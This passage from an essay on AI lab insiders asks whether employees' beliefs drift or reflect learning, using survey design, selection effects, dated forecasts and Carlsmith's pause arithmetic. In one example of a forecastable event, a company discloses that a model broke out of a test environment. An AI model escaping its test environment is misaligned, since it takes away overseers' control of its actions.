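His public views have changed little, and he still argues for rules that would constrain his employer. But this comparison is a limited test. Four months is short beside Ellsberg's two or three years, and an essay about policy is weak evidence of whether he has changed his mind about Anthropic itself. In November he put off judging the company's culture until he saw it up close, and he wrote that companies' ability to revise their safety policies showed the limits of relying on those policies. Three months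 after he arrived, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Comparing his present and earlier opinions on the culture and the safety policies would show much more about how his beliefs have changed than his writing on treaties can.

### What surveys could add

There is little systematic evidence on how insiders' beliefs drift. Much of the argument relies on testimony like Gao's, and the research on what safety experts believe wasn't designed to detect changes of mind. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on 17 interviews with such experts and found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. It used interviews because many opinions in the field exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". This also makes drift hard to study, because researchers can't compare someone's current opinion with an earlier one that was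 never recorded.

Seventeen people are too few to compare employers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight of them worked at labs and nine didn't, and that five of the lab workers (63%) and three of the others (33%) were optimistic about alignment, making eight optimists in all. Even if employment had nothing to do with optimism, at least five of those eight optimists would work at labs about 24% of the time by chance.

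A survey of thousands would fix this problem, but not the harder one of explaining why insiders and outsiders differ. If 70% of lab staff trusted their leaders and 40% of outside researchers did, the staff's views might have drifted after they joined, they might have learned something that raised their trust, or they might have trusted the leaders before they applied. Only a survey of the same people before they joined and again later could separate these explanations.

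A study of how insiders' beliefs change would also have to follow the people who leave. Suppose 100 recruits each think there is a 60% chance that their lab will keep a promise that requires sacrifice. After two years, good evidence has moved half of them up to 80% and the other half down to 40%, so the average is still 60%. If half of the group at 40% then resigns, the average among the remaining 75 rises to about 67%. The staff would seem to have grown more trusting since they joined, but the increase comes from the resignations, and every change in belief was a response to good evidence.

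### Telling learning from drift

The example depends on the fact that people should not be able to predict which way evidence will move their beliefs. A recruit who starts at 60% may end up higher or lower, but if she already expects to be at 80% in two years, she should either be at 80% now or suspect that something other than evidence will move her. Mikhail Samin used the same idea when he complained that Anthropic's leaders changed their minds in only one direction.

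Growing fonder of a lab after joining it is better evidence of bias in a large group than in one person. A single recruit may have learned something good about the lab. If hundreds of recruits in different years nearly all grow fonder of their labs, and outsiders who follow the same events don't, then either recruits keep learning unexpectedly good things in private or their views are drifting for reasons other than evidence. The first explanation becomes less believable with each new group, because its members could have learned from earlier recruits to expect good news.

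Dated forecasts test individuals better. Gao's claim that lab staff underpredict alarming failures is easy to turn into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company will disclose this year that a model broke out of a test environment. Suppose a lab researcher gives ten such events a 20% chance each, and six happen. If the events are independent and her forecasts are sound, six or more would happen less than 1% of the time. If one faulty test set-up caused all six, they count as one mistake. An outsider's forecasts on the same questions would show whether she was unusually wrong or the year was unusually bad.

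An employee often can't publish a forecast that draws on confidential results, but she could leave a dated copy with someone she trusts, to be opened after the launch. If Pachocki had done this in mid-2023, his friends would have had proof a year later that he had known something.

Forecasts can only test beliefs about events that happen soon enough to check. A researcher who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores may still be very bad at predicting whether alignment methods will work on superintelligence. That second belief is the most likely to drift, because nothing corrects it.

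An outsider has to judge such beliefs by the reasons behind them. When a friend at a lab has become more relaxed about AI, the outsider can ask what changed her mind and whether it would persuade someone who had never met her colleagues. A published experiment would meet that standard, but her sense that her colleagues are careful would not, though it may be accurate.

Carlsmith's essay gives reasons that readers can check. He doubts that a pause could last for decades, partly because of an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could catch up with a paused frontier in a little over two years, because a tenfold gap takes just over three halvings to close. A reader who thinks that progress would slow during a pause, as Carlsmith expects, can use a longer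 halving time and get a later date.

He also estimates when a delay would be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a risk of 0.75%, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, he concludes that another year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks such a reduction would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Readers who suspect that working at Anthropic has influenced him can assess these figures on their merits.

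The views of people who have left a lab are another check, because they no longer have the colleagues or the job. Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years as a safety researcher there. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the race to human-level AI "a very risky gamble" and said no lab had a solution to alignment. Carlsmith said much the same before he joined Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger said it about superintelligence while working there. When people in such different positions agree, drift is a poor explanation for the belief. They disagree much more about whether a worried person should work at a lab, so an outsider should look for the effects of drift in their answers to that question.

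People who leave can also drift towards the opinions of their new friends. How long they stayed matters too. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, says Jacob Coxon spent three years at Anthropic, but he was there for only the last four months of that period, so he may have formed some of his views about the company before he joined.

The experience of someone who left a lab years ago may be a poor guide to the pressures on staff today. Jacob Hilton, who studied how AI systems learn from rewards at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from the commercial side, and that there had still been room then for research with no product in mind. He thought conditions were probably different now. If he left OpenAI with his judgement intact, that is only modest evidence that someone who joined in 2026 will.
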